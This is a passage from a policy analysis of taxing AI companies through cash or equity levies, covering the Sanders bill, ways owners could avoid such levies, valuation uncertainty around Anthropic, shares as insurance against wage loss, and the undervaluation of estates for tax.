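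Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a $1 million penalty for companies that fail to hand over the shares, but in the bill that penalty is for not filing a return. The penalty for underpayment is far bigger. It raises the Treasury's target stake from 50 to 60 percent, which takes 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones. Read literally, the bill adds this penalty to the original tax, so a company that handed over nothing would owe 250 new shares per 100, and the Treasury would own 71 percent.

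### Where a price comes back

The fund's 5 percent payout is based on the average of its month-end values. The Treasury could choose how to value unlisted shares but would have to value them at least once a year. In the earlier example of an unlisted company with $100 billion of book value and an $852 billion funding round, a half stake would support a payout of $21.3 billion a year at the funding-round price and $2.5 billion at book value. A tax office normally faces an owner who argues for a low value, but no one involved here would want one, because the administration that chose the method would also get credit for the checks.

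To make its yearly payout, the fund would need cash as well as a valuation of its shares. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at Michigan, points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to get revenue. If the fund were worth the $7 trillion that Sanders's office estimates, the payout would be $350 billion a year, almost four times what Anthropic raised from the public in the biggest IPO ever. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares each year, its 50 percent stake would fall to about 30 percent in ten years. It could push the companies to pay dividends instead, but private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares, which would postpone the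 problem.

A price also matters when a company has other businesses. Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, and the levy would then apply only to the AI company. Alphabet's shareholders would own both companies, so they would save 50 cents of levy for every dollar of assets they kept out of the AI company. Alphabet could plausibly assign the brand, the customer contracts and the data centers each to either company. The Treasury couldn't tell whether the split was fair without valuing the assets each company received.

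The $200 million receipts threshold needs no valuation, but it creates a cliff. A start-up worth $10 billion with $199 million of AI receipts owes nothing. If it earns another $2 million, its owners lose half the company. The bill makes the threshold harder to evade by counting companies under common control as one, assigning a predecessor's receipts to a new company, and requiring large customers to report what they buy. These rules wouldn't stop a start-up from turning customers away in December, or from licensing its model for a small fee to an independent partner that collects the revenue. The cliff doesn't affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far above the threshold, and would mostly hold back companies that might compete with them. A rate that rose gradually from zero would remove the cliff, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates as an option.

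### Emptying the shares

Owners who can't dispute a share's value can still try to reduce it. They would have plenty of time, since Congress would debate the bill for months and the levy would start 90 days after it passed. These are the main ways they could do it, and how the bill deals with each.

| Move | Rule in the Sanders bill |
|---|---|
| Pay a large dividend before the levy | None |
| Replace part of the shares with notes or revenue-sharing contracts | None, unless officials treat them as stock |
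| Shift profits to a sister company | Companies must separate AI from other businesses, with no shared directors or joint ventures |
| Put control in a contract instead of a share | None |
| Move abroad | The tax still applies if the same shareholders keep a majority, or if the managers and much of the business stay in the US |

Dividends are the simplest way to reduce what the levy collects. If a $1,000 billion company pays out $100 billion in cash the day before the levy, the Treasury gets half of $900 billion, and the old shareholders end up with $550 billion instead of $500 billion. The rule on buybacks doesn't prevent this, because a dividend leaves the number of shares unchanged.

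A company can remove more value from its shares by issuing notes, since it doesn't need to have the cash. If a $1 trillion company gives its shareholders notes that promise them $300 billion over time, its shares are then worth $700 billion, and the Treasury's half is worth $350 billion. The bill defines a corporation's equity as stock, which excludes both notes and contracts that pay investors a percentage of revenue, although a share of a partnership's profits would count. American courts sometimes treat debt that behaves like stock as stock, and the Treasury could write regulations on this, but each case would mean a lawsuit. Saez and Zucman accept that a tax on stock encourages companies to borrow, and they suggest taxing corporate bonds as well. A revenue-sharing contract is neither, so it would need its own rule.

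The separation rules make using a sister company harder but don't prevent it. Founders could own a company that holds the brand and charges the AI company $20 billion a year for it, and half of that would come out of the fund's share. After the levy, the fund would have half the votes and could oppose such a contract, but it couldn't undo one signed before then.

Giving the Treasury a copy of each class of share covers most special voting rights. Anthropic's co-founders control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and under the bill the Treasury would presumably receive a second one and split those votes with them. But copying shares wouldn't cover a veto or a right to choose directors that a company put in a contract.

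### Waiting for a sale

Under existing law, people whose AI shares keep rising already owe no tax on the gain until they sell, according to ITEP, a tax research group. The tax office doesn't have to value the shares before then, but owners profit from the delay. Suppose a $1 billion stake grows 10 percent a year for ten years and the tax rate on gains is 25 percent. An owner who pays every year ends with $2.06 billion, and one who pays only at the end has $2.20 billion. In the United States, an owner who never sells can leave the shares to heirs, who owe no income tax on the gain made before the owner's death.

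With a deferral account, the government still waits to collect, but it takes a fixed share of the asset instead of a tax on the gain. Galle, Gamage and Shanske, the law professors who helped draft Proposition 40, proposed one in 2023, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that the state's notional stake would carry no control rights. Saez and Zucman propose something similar for a private company with a single owner and no spare cash. The government's notional stake would grow by 0.2 percent of the company each year, and the government would collect when the owner sold the business, issued stock to others or listed it. After ten years the stake would be about 2 percent, or $20 billion if the company sold for $1 trillion.

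Under the text of Proposition 40 published by the California Secretary of State, an owner whose tax bill was larger than all their listed assets could attach unlisted holdings to an account and pay nothing on them at first. The state would take 5 percent of any money or property the owner later took out. The contract would continue if the owner left California and would bind the estate at death.

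A founder with no listed shares and 3 percent of a company valued at $852 billion would owe an ordinary tax of $1.28 billion. With an account, if the company fell to $300 billion before the founder sold, the tax would be 5 percent of $9 billion, or $450 million. If it rose to $2 trillion, the tax would be $3 billion. The state charges no interest because its 5 percent grows or shrinks with the company. Proposition 40 also let owners pay in five yearly installments, with a charge of 7.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance. That would have cost this founder an extra $192 million, and the founder would still have needed a valuation at the start.

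The account also required some valuation. A founder who also had $500 million of listed shares would have qualified only if the private stake was worth more than about $9.5 billion. Owners could also close an account at the end of any year without selling, using Proposition 40's ordinary valuation rules. Those rules referred to prices and funding rounds around 31 December 2026, and the text didn't clearly update the date for an account closed in, say, 2035. Unless the tax board filled that gap, founders would have closed their accounts whenever the old figures favored them.

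The economist Alan Auerbach proposed a different tax at sale in 1991. It needs only the sale price, the length of ownership and a safe interest rate. The owner pays a percentage that rises each year by just enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. With a 4 percent interest rate and a 25 percent tax rate, the owner keeps

sale price × (1.03 ÷ 1.04)ⁿ

after n years. Over one more year, an asset that earns 4 percent leaves the owner exactly 3 percent better off after tax, the same as selling it and putting the money in a taxed savings account. So there is no reason to hold on just to put off the tax.

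Under Auerbach's tax, a founder who sells a stake for $10 billion after ten years pays about $920 million. An investor who bought a stake for $9.9 billion ten years ago and sells it for $10 billion pays the same amount. An ordinary 25 percent tax on gains would take $2.5 billion from the founder and $25 million from the investor. Auerbach's defense is that both faced the same tax when they chose to invest, however their investments turned out. Many voters would think the tax lets founders off lightly and charges people who barely gained. The tax works very well when past values are unknown, but it is a poor way to capture an AI fortune that began near zero.

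### Claims that pay only above a threshold

The government could also ask AI companies for warrants, as it did with the banks in 2008. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion and the government receives warrants to buy 5 percent of its shares at a price that values the company at $1,500 billion. If the company is worth $1,200 billion when the warrants expire, they are worthless. If it is worth $3,000 billion, they are worth 5 percent of the extra $1,500 billion, or $75 billion, ignoring the small effect of the new shares. An ordinary 5 percent stake would be worth $60 billion in the first case and $150 billion in the second.

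The government and the company can agree on a warrant, which lets the government buy shares later at a fixed price, without agreeing on what the company is worth today. The fixed price still determines how good a deal it is. The contract also needs to lower that price when the company pays a large dividend, or owners could take out the gains before the government bought in. The Treasury and the banks argued over the value of the 2008 warrants because the banks wanted to buy them back early. A government that held its warrants until the company listed, and then used them to buy shares or auctioned them, would have much less to argue about.

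OpenAI already has such an arrangement with its nonprofit. When the company reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of it and a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

A windfall pledge is a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this for AI companies in 2020 as the "windfall clause". If a company pledged a fifth of its yearly profits above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion), a profit of $1.5 trillion would trigger a payment of $60 billion. A profit of $400 billion, which would be a record for any company, would trigger nothing. Companies are more likely to agree to such a pledge because they will probably never have to pay, but a company could become the most valuable in the world and still owe nothing under it.

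All these contingent claims let optimists and skeptics sign the same contract. Someone who thinks OpenAI is worth $300 billion expects the warrant to cost the company nothing, while someone who thinks it is worth $5 trillion expects the warrant to bring the public a large sum. Auction theory also supports using such claims to raise revenue.

### Too much control or too little

American Action Forum, which opposes the Sanders bill, objects most to the directors the bill would put on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment, even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. American Action Forum also warns that one owner with directors at every AI company would weaken competition. The bill bars the fund from coordinating competitors, but that would be hard to enforce when all its directors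 have the same instructions.

With exactly half of the votes, the fund wouldn't have a majority, so private shareholders could block it if they all voted together. In a listed company with thousands of shareholders they rarely would, so the fund would usually win.

Avi-Yonah objects that the original plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz gives the government too little control. He thinks regulation is the main reason to have a corporate tax, and he wants the government to hold a golden share, a special share with a veto over certain decisions, as it does in US Steel. A golden share needs no valuation either. The government could also separate money from control by taking non-voting shares for the money and, if it wanted a veto, a golden share limited to safety decisions. Sanders's design gives the fund a vote on everything, including which products to drop and whom to hire as chief executive, and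 the case for that is weaker than the case for either non-voting shares or a safety veto alone.

Dilution alone is a weaker complaint, since the tax works by reducing what existing shareholders own, and a cash tax of the same value would cost them as much. Avi-Yonah recalls the economist Dean Baker's older idea of replacing the 21 percent corporate tax with 21 percent of each company's stock, on the argument that the government already shares in profits and losses at that rate. Avi-Yonah also worries that a levy repeated every year could dilute private owners completely. At Saez and Zucman's rate of 0.2 percent a year, private owners would still hold about 82 percent after a century.

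The effect on investment is more serious. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that investors would put less money into AI, but expect demand to be strong enough to withstand the tax. That is plausible for a stake of a few percent, but hard to believe for a levy that takes half the company and then makes any data center worth less than twice its cost unprofitable for the private owners.

### A tax or a taking

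The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to argue that a levy in shares is such a taking. If a court agreed, the government would owe fair market value for the shares, so it would have to price the company after all and raise nothing.

Supporters of a tax paid in new shares say it is not a taking, because no owner loses an existing share. That argument seems weak, since the owners would be suing over the value their shares lost. A better argument is that American governments have long collected taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. Some legal scholars read later cases as allowing a tax on interchangeable property, such as money, but treating a demand for one particular asset as a taking. Listed shares are close to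 cash, though no court has ruled on whether they qualify. OpenAI shares are much less like cash, because few people can buy or sell them. The legal case for a tax paid in shares is therefore weakest for unlisted companies, where the tax would be most useful.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the largest constitutional question is whether the law must state the tax in dollars, even if the company pays in shares. If it must, the Treasury would need to value each company to work out how many shares the company owed. Owners could also argue that the levy is a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population. A small stake would still face these arguments, but a court would have less reason to accept them.

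### Delay and repeal

The drawback of waiting is that the money comes late. Proposition 40's backers wanted the money to make up for federal cuts to health funding, but a founder's deferral account might have paid nothing until the founder died. A government with good credit can borrow in the meantime, but it will have to give lenders a guess at how much it will eventually collect.

A later legislature can also cancel a tax that nobody has paid yet. If there is a 3 percent chance of repeal each year, a $10 billion claim due in 20 years has a 54 percent chance of surviving, so it is worth about $5.4 billion before interest. Owners who expect a repeal will put off selling, which gives them longer to lobby for one. Proposition 40 would have limited this risk by requiring a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature for any amendment, and by allowing only amendments that furthered the measure's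 purposes. An ordinary federal tax has no such protection. Company pledges can change too. OpenAI once promised its nonprofit all returns above a cap, and the 2025 reorganization replaced that promise with the foundation's shares and warrant.

Shares in a public fund are harder to cancel quietly, because Congress would have to give back something that voters already own and perhaps receive a check from every year. It would be easier to undo a stake by selling it back to the company at a low price, as happened with the first bank warrants. Requiring the fund to sell only at public auction would make that much harder to do unnoticed.

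## How much the uncertainty costs under each method

A cash tax requires a single figure for a company's value, while a levy in kind does not. How much this matters depends on how wide the range of outcomes is, as a simple model illustrates.

### Three possible futures

Suppose that an AI company will turn out to be worth one of three amounts. The numbers are invented, and interest is ignored.

| Case | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
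|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Middle | 30% | $1,000 billion | $300 billion |
| High | 10% | $10,000 billion | $1,000 billion |

The mean value is the sum of the last column, $1,360 billion. The median is only $100 billion, because the low case is more likely than not. Investors who hold many such bets would pay close to the mean, so that is roughly the fair market value. An appraiser who reported the most likely value instead would understate it by a factor of almost fourteen.

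Nearly three quarters of the mean comes from a case with one chance in ten. If a second assessor moves five points of probability from the high case to the low one, making them 5 and 65 percent, the mean falls 36 percent to $865 billion. A third assessor who moves five points the other way gets $1,855 billion, more than twice as much as the second. None of them has made a mistake, because telling a 5 percent chance from a 10 percent chance by experience would take well over a hundred similar companies, and only a handful exist.

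### What each method collects

A 5 percent cash tax on the mean valuation is $68 billion. A 5 percent shareholding is worth $5 billion in the low case, $50 billion in the middle and $500 billion in the high, and its expected value is also $68 billion. The cash tax takes 68 percent of the company's value in the low case, 6.8 percent in the middle and 0.7 percent in the high.

| Public claim | Low case | Middle case | High case | Average |
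|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% cash tax on the mean | $68 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| 5% cash tax, second assessor | $43 billion | $43 billion | $43 billion | $43 billion |
| 0.5% cash tax a year for ten years | $11 billion | $52 billion | $457 billion | $68 billion |
| 5% shareholding | $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion | $68 billion |

The calculation for the annual tax assumes that everyone learns which case is true after the first payment, so nine of the ten payments use the right value. The annual tax therefore behaves much more like a shareholding than a single cash tax.

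With an assessor, the two sides would dispute $25 billion of tax, the gap between the first two rows, and each could reasonably spend heavily on lawyers. A market price would avoid that dispute because everyone would use the same figure. But a correct price of $1,360 billion would still have a 60 percent chance of falling by 93 percent, and averaging the price over several months would not help if the news that caused the fall came after that.

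Owners can protect themselves from this if the company can sell new shares quickly. A company that owes $68 billion on the valuation date could sell $68 billion of new shares that day to pay the tax. Its old shareholders would then own 95 percent of the company, whatever its later value, as they would after a 5 percent levy in kind. The cash tax would therefore cost them no more than the levy, but the 5 percent stake would go to new investors instead of the public.

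Anthropic could probably have done this, since it raised $81 billion in its IPO, but OpenAI might struggle. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). A 5 percent tax at the lower valuation would be $62.5 billion, about three times what it is trying to raise.

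A national government can bear the uncertainty more easily than a founder. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so getting $5 billion instead of $68 billion would hardly change its budget, whereas a bill for 68 percent of a company could ruin its owners. But shares would bring in less than the cash tax in nine cases out of ten, and the official who chose them would face the political problem of explaining why.

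Self-assessment performs worst under this uncertainty. Suppose the owner declares a value for the year, everyone then learns which case is true, and a buyer appears with probability L. Each extra dollar declared costs the owner 5 cents in tax. It saves a dollar only if a buyer appears and the company is worth more than the declared value, so the owner stops raising that value once the chance of both falls below 5 percent.

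| Chance that a buyer appears (L) | Best declaration | Tax | Owner's expected loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Zero | Zero | $27 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $5 billion | $126 billion |
| 20% | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | $180 billion |
| 60% | $10,000 billion | $500 billion | Zero |

The owner never declares the mean. When L is 20 percent, the public collects $50 billion, but the owner also expects to lose $180 billion to a private buyer who gets the company cheaply in the high case. Letting owners change their price at any time, as Posner and Weyl suggest, would remove most of that loss, provided owners hear the news before buyers do.

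### What real valuations rest on

Real valuations of Anthropic depend on guesses about revenue several years away. Bankers often value fast-growing companies on expected sales, but usually not two years ahead. For Anthropic, they used the company's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Wang, in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. The offer price valued the company at almost eight times that forecast.

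Bankers considered comparing Anthropic with listed companies including Cloudflare, Palantir and SpaceX, which in August traded at between 41.6 and 53 times their expected 2026 revenue. Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to take in roughly $52 billion in 2026, so those multiples would value it at between $2.2 trillion and $2.8 trillion. None of the three companies mainly sells AI models, so there is little reason to choose one multiple over another.

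Other valuations start from the cash a company is expected to produce. In June, PitchBook's analyst assumed that Anthropic would have $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after all costs and investment) in 2030, that this would grow 3 percent a year afterward, and that investors wanted a 12 percent annual return. Dividing the middle of that range by 9 percent (12 minus 3) gives a value of about $1.4 trillion in 2030, which is worth about $900 billion four years earlier. That is close to the $965 billion at which investors had valued the company in May.

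The finance professor Aswath Damodaran used a required return of 9.74 percent in his valuation of Anthropic. At that rate, the cash PitchBook forecasts would be worth $1.3 trillion, 45 percent more than in PitchBook's own valuation. This supports the argument in Phalippou (2026), *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. Phalippou jokes that the gap between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes from assuming growth of 3 or 3.5 percent. This exaggerates the effect of growth, as the extra half point adds only about 6 percent in PitchBook's calculation.

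Anthropic has also committed to heavy spending before it knows its revenue. It has signed leases and other deals worth $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The cash from its share sales easily covers the first year, but paying for the rest depends on future customers and lenders. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) notes that the company's bond rating is BB+, just below the grade that cautious lenders want.

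Fixed commitments like these widen the range of outcomes. Suppose a company expects $500 billion of revenue, has committed to $250 billion of computing and has $100 billion of other fixed costs. Its expected profit is $150 billion, which a 30 percent shortfall in revenue would wipe out. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* column's estimate that Anthropic would need over $600 billion of yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments.

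Few forecasts for 2030 reach that. The broker CLSA expects $520 billion, and the research firm New Street expects more than $500 billion. Goldman, which was helping to sell Anthropic's shares, expects $685 billion, but it also expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing and to have no positive free cash flow before 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*).

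Earlier forecasts were often far too low. In January, the investment firm Coatue told prospective investors that Anthropic would have $18 billion of revenue in 2026, according to Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*. By November, Goldman expected almost three times as much. On its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, Anthropic was briefly worth more than the $1.995 trillion that Coatue had projected for 2030.

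Forecasters who gave a range did little better. In April, FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gave a median forecast of $643 billion for Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, and a 10 percent chance that the value would exceed $1.04 trillion. The actual figure, on the same narrow count of shares, was $1.28 trillion. One miss doesn't prove the range was too narrow, but a tax office would have had no better forecast to rely on.

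### How far apart analysts stood in autumn 2026

Most analysts who cover Anthropic publish a price target, the price they expect the shares to reach, usually within about a year. Multiplying each target by the press's figure of 18 billion shares gives a value for the whole company.

| Who | Target per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case (October) | | $144 billion |
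| Hedgeye, analyst recommending a short sale | $59 | $1.1 trillion |
| New Constructs, middle case (October) | | $1.1 trillion |
| Damodaran (October) | | $1.5 trillion |
| New Street and CLSA | $105 | $1.9 trillion |
| Wedbush | $120 | $2.2 trillion |
| Canaccord Genuity | $135 | $2.4 trillion |
| Needham | $150 | $2.7 trillion |
| Melius | $155 | $2.8 trillion |
| Highest target | $300 | $5.4 trillion |

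Three of the price targets come from Chittum, the New Street target from Seyfferth (2026), *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, and the highest, $300, from Zonebourse's *L'analyste le plus optimiste sur Anthropic vise... 300 USD !*. Without the $300 target, the values based on these targets range from $1.1 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and a 5 percent cash tax would range from $53 billion to $140 billion. With the $300 target, the tax could be $270 billion.

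The $144 billion figure is the weakest in the table. New Constructs, a research firm that doubts Anthropic has a viable business, published it before Anthropic's accounts were public, and Anthropic turned out to hold more than $110 billion in cash. The estimate therefore leaves little value for the business. The firm's calculation of what a $2 trillion valuation requires is more useful. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 and a profit twice as large as Nvidia's latest. That assumes an after-tax profit of only 10 percent of revenue. With the 27.5 percent operating margin that Damodaran assumed, about half as much revenue would be enough.

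Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, but his estimates for that year range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He compared the exercise to reading a kindergartner's report card to decide how much to save for college.

Analysts who differ only slightly about next year's revenue can differ widely about a company's value. The Hedgeye analyst who recommended a short sale, a bet that the shares will fall, expected revenue of $120 billion in 2027. That was 12 percent below the other analysts' average of $136 billion, but his target was about half of theirs. He thought investors were becoming reluctant to pay for data centers, which would leave Anthropic short of computing power. A colleague at the same firm said in an interview that the price was attractive for long-term investors,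 according to 凤凰网's *同一机构两份相反报告* (2026). The colleague gave Anthropic a 15 to 20 percent chance of becoming the Microsoft of office work. If that is the high case in the model, and the middle case stays at 30 percent, the mean is $1,855 billion at 15 percent and $2,350 billion at 20, so one analyst's uncertainty would move the mean by about half a trillion dollars.

The same price target can also lead to different advice. Just before the listing, when Anthropic was offering shares at $70 to $78, New Street recommended buying them, with a target of $105. CLSA used the same target in December, after the price had passed it, and rated the shares a hold, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜里昂：首予Anthropic“持有”评级及目标价105美元* (2026). A tax office would need only the targets.

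Brokers' targets probably understate the disagreement. Fifteen of the 17 analysts that Bloomberg tracked recommended buying, and FactSet, another data company, found no analyst who recommended selling. Many brokers want business from the companies they cover, which may explain why the lowest figures in the table come from independent research firms.

### When wages fall

So far a dollar has counted the same in every case, which is roughly right for a rich investor with many holdings. But most people live on wages and would need money most if AI replaced their work. Anthropic told investors that its market could be worth $30 trillion, which is about the size of the US economy and includes human labor that AI might replace. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) called the figure as much marketing as math. To the extent it is right, however, an Anthropic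 share is partly a claim on wages other people will lose.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains how a shift in income from wages to capital could increase inequality. Everyone can work, but a few people own most of the capital, and even fewer own the AI companies, so most of the shifted income would go to people who are already wealthy.

*Hedging the Singularity*, by Federal Reserve Board economist Chen (2026), models AI shares as insurance against this. The model includes a small chance each year of a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, the jump raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy at that moment, so their shares pay out when the household is short of money.

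Households are therefore willing to pay extra for AI shares. If the chance of such a jump is 1 percent a year, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares at 13.3 times. If it is 0.1 percent, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. So part of a high AI share price may be an insurance premium rather than a forecast of profits. A risk of human extinction reduces the premium, because investors would not be alive to collect.

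The household can buy only listed shares, and founders and early investors hold the rest. Chen argues that most of the premium would vanish if the public could buy those shares too. This is a reason for a public claim on unlisted AI companies, since a public fund could hold shares that most households can't buy.

Chen also argues that households without this insurance might rationally vote to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely. In the preface, Chen says that this result is wrong as stated and holds only if there is no extinction risk. The paper deserves some caution because AI agents wrote everything except the preface and most of one appendix.

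The table applies Chen's assumptions to the three-case model. In his main example, an extra dollar is worth (1 ÷ 0.75)⁴ = 3.2 times as much to a household whose consumption has fallen by 25 percent. The table weights the money in each case this way and compares a 5 percent shareholding with a $68 billion cash tax that the government saves in safe bonds.

| What happens to household consumption | Shareholding | Saved cash tax |
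|---|---|---|
| No change in any case | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Falls 25% in the high case | $176 billion | $83 billion |
| Rises 25% in the high case | $38 billion | $64 billion |
| Falls 25% in the low case | $74 billion | $156 billion |

The case for a shareholding rests on the second row, where AI companies get rich while wages fall and the shares are worth twice as much as the cash. In the third row, AI makes everybody richer, so the public needs the money least when the shares pay most. In the last row, AI replaces workers, but competition pushes prices so low that the AI company earns little. The shares are then poor insurance, and the cash is worth twice as much. This last outcome is plausible, since New Constructs argues that free open-source models make it hard for companies like Anthropic to profit.

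Even when the insurance works, a small stake covers little of a worker's lost pay. In the high case, 5 percent of the company is worth $500 billion, a one-time amount of about $1,470 per American. A worker on $60,000 who loses a quarter of their pay loses $15,000 every year. Half of the company, as in the Sanders bill, would be worth about $14,700 per American, which is still less than one year's loss.

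The insurance argument also doesn't require a levy in shares if the company is listed. A government could collect the $68 billion in cash and buy 5 percent of the company on the exchange. It can't easily do that with an unlisted company.

A government could also tax AI's winners after wages fall. Chen considers a jump that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so that household consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the winners would then leave the household with 3.5 times what it consumed before the jump, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest, in a primer on public finance under advanced AI, that taxes on consumption could replace much of the revenue lost from wages, at least at first. Neither tax requires valuing a company. But a later government has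 to be willing and able to collect the tax from owners who have become far richer and more powerful, whereas a shareholding would already belong to the public.

### If the shares crash

The objection to a large public holding is that the public could lose money when it can least afford to. If AI investment collapsed, the fund's shares would lose value, and tax revenue from capital gains and well-paid staff would also fall. If the crash caused a recession, many people outside the industry would be short of money too. Ortutay describes lenders who fear that AI companies have borrowed too much, and several technology companies have recently canceled their listings.

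Suppose the model's low case is a crash that cuts household consumption by 10 percent, while the other cases leave it unchanged. The shareholding is then worth $70 billion and the saved cash $89 billion. If the high case also cuts consumption, the shareholding becomes worth as much as the cash when that cut reaches about 9 percent. So the crash is a good argument against relying on AI shares if AI is unlikely to lower wages much, but a weaker one if AI could lower them by a quarter.

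The damage from a crash also depends on whether the government has to sell. According to Chittum, Facebook's shares fell 54 percent below their offer price within months of the company's 2012 listing and took until the following summer to recover. A fund that could wait would have lost nothing, but one that had promised yearly checks might have had to sell near the bottom or cut the checks.

The usual protection is to spread the money over many industries, as Norway does by investing its oil revenue abroad. A fund that replaced its AI shares with a broad mix of investments would be safer in an AI crash, but it would give up most of its insurance against AI replacing workers.

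### What would settle it

A tax office could use options on Anthropic's shares to see whether the market's range of possible values is as wide as the model's. Suppose investors could buy an option to purchase the whole company in the model for $5,000 billion once everyone knows which case is true. The option would be worth $500 billion if the high case has a 10 percent chance, and $250 billion if it has a 5 percent chance. The two assessors' valuations differ by 36 percent, but one's price for this option is half the other's, so the option's price would be better evidence of which assessor was right. Real options would need to run for several years to be much use, and their prices would include any insurance premium.

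The case for holding AI shares as insurance depends mainly on whether AI companies gain value when wages fall. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can check whether they rise on news that AI is replacing workers and fall on news of cheap rival models. Several years of data on wages and AI companies' profits would be better evidence, but a government that waits for it may have to pay much more for the shares.

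## What happened when owners faced assessors

Governments are likely to lose money on uncertain valuations in the long run, because the mistakes don't even out. Owners supply most of the figures that assessors use, and they contest only the mistakes that cost them money. Estate taxes, wealth taxes, share options and shareholder lawsuits give some idea of how much owners gain this way.

Declared wealth can fall after a tax because owners declare a lower value for assets they still hold, hide assets, save less, or move away. A better assessor helps only with the first response, and several of the best-known studies mostly measured the other three.

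### American estates

The US estate tax takes up to 40 percent of what the richest Americans leave, and a family partnership can shrink the taxable amount without anyone hiding or selling anything. Suppose a widow moves $100 million of listed shares into a partnership that her children run, and keeps a 99 percent interest with no vote. When she dies, her estate owns that interest instead of the shares. An outsider would pay much less than $99 million for it, because they couldn't sell the shares or demand a payout. If the estate's appraiser takes off 35 percent, the estate reports about $64 million. Ignoring exemptions, the tax falls from $40 million to about $26 million, and the children can later close the partnership and divide the shares.

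Two months before Albert Strangi died in Texas in 1994, his son-in-law moved about $10 million of Strangi's assets, mostly cash and securities, into a family partnership. The estate valued the resulting interest at about $6.6 million. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disputed this, and in 2005 a federal appeals court counted the full $10 million because Strangi had gone on using the assets as his own. Families who ran their partnerships more carefully often kept the discount. The IRS had conceded in 1993 that it wouldn't reject a minority discount just because relatives held the rest of the company. In 2016 the Treasury proposed rules to disallow many of these discounts, but it withdrew them the next year.

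In *A Comparison of Wealth Estimates for America's Wealthiest Decedents Using Tax Data*, IRS statisticians Raub, Johnson and Newcomb matched estate tax returns to the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. For the 181 people who were on the list when they died, the estates reported on average half of what *Forbes* had estimated.

Most of the gap between estate tax returns and *Forbes* estimates has no known cause or comes from something other than discounts claimed for tax purposes. The IRS began recording discounts in 2004, and 64.4 percent of the matched returns filed from then on claimed at least one. These estates reported 47 percent of the *Forbes* figure on average. Adding back the discounts raised this to 54 percent, so a ban on them would have closed 7 points of a 53-point gap. Adding property held jointly with a spouse raised the figure to 58 percent. *Forbes* estimates also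 include trusts that pay the person an income, which the estate tax often leaves out, and they miss private debts. Some of the estimates may be wrong, and in 15.5 percent of cases the estate reported more than *Forbes* had.

Raub and colleagues think the tax return and the *Forbes* figure agree best for people whose assets trade in a ready market. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Shares in closely held companies made up 30 percent of assets in the estates closest to or above the *Forbes* figure, and 16 percent in the estates furthest below it. The estates furthest below also had more real estate and more debt. So private shares don't automatically lead to a low return. But families may have moved many such shares into trusts long before the death, and the return wouldn't show those.

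The penalties do little to discourage a low valuation. An estate pays one only if it reported 65 percent or less of the correct value. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the estate reported 40 percent or less of the value. At the 20 percent rate, an estate that underpays by $100 keeps the $100 if the IRS misses it, and pays a $20 penalty on top of the tax if the IRS corrects it. Underreporting therefore saves money on average unless the chance of correction is above 83 percent (100 ÷ 120). An estate that reports 66 percent of the correct value owes no penalty if corrected, only the unpaid tax plus interest.

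### What wealth taxes set off

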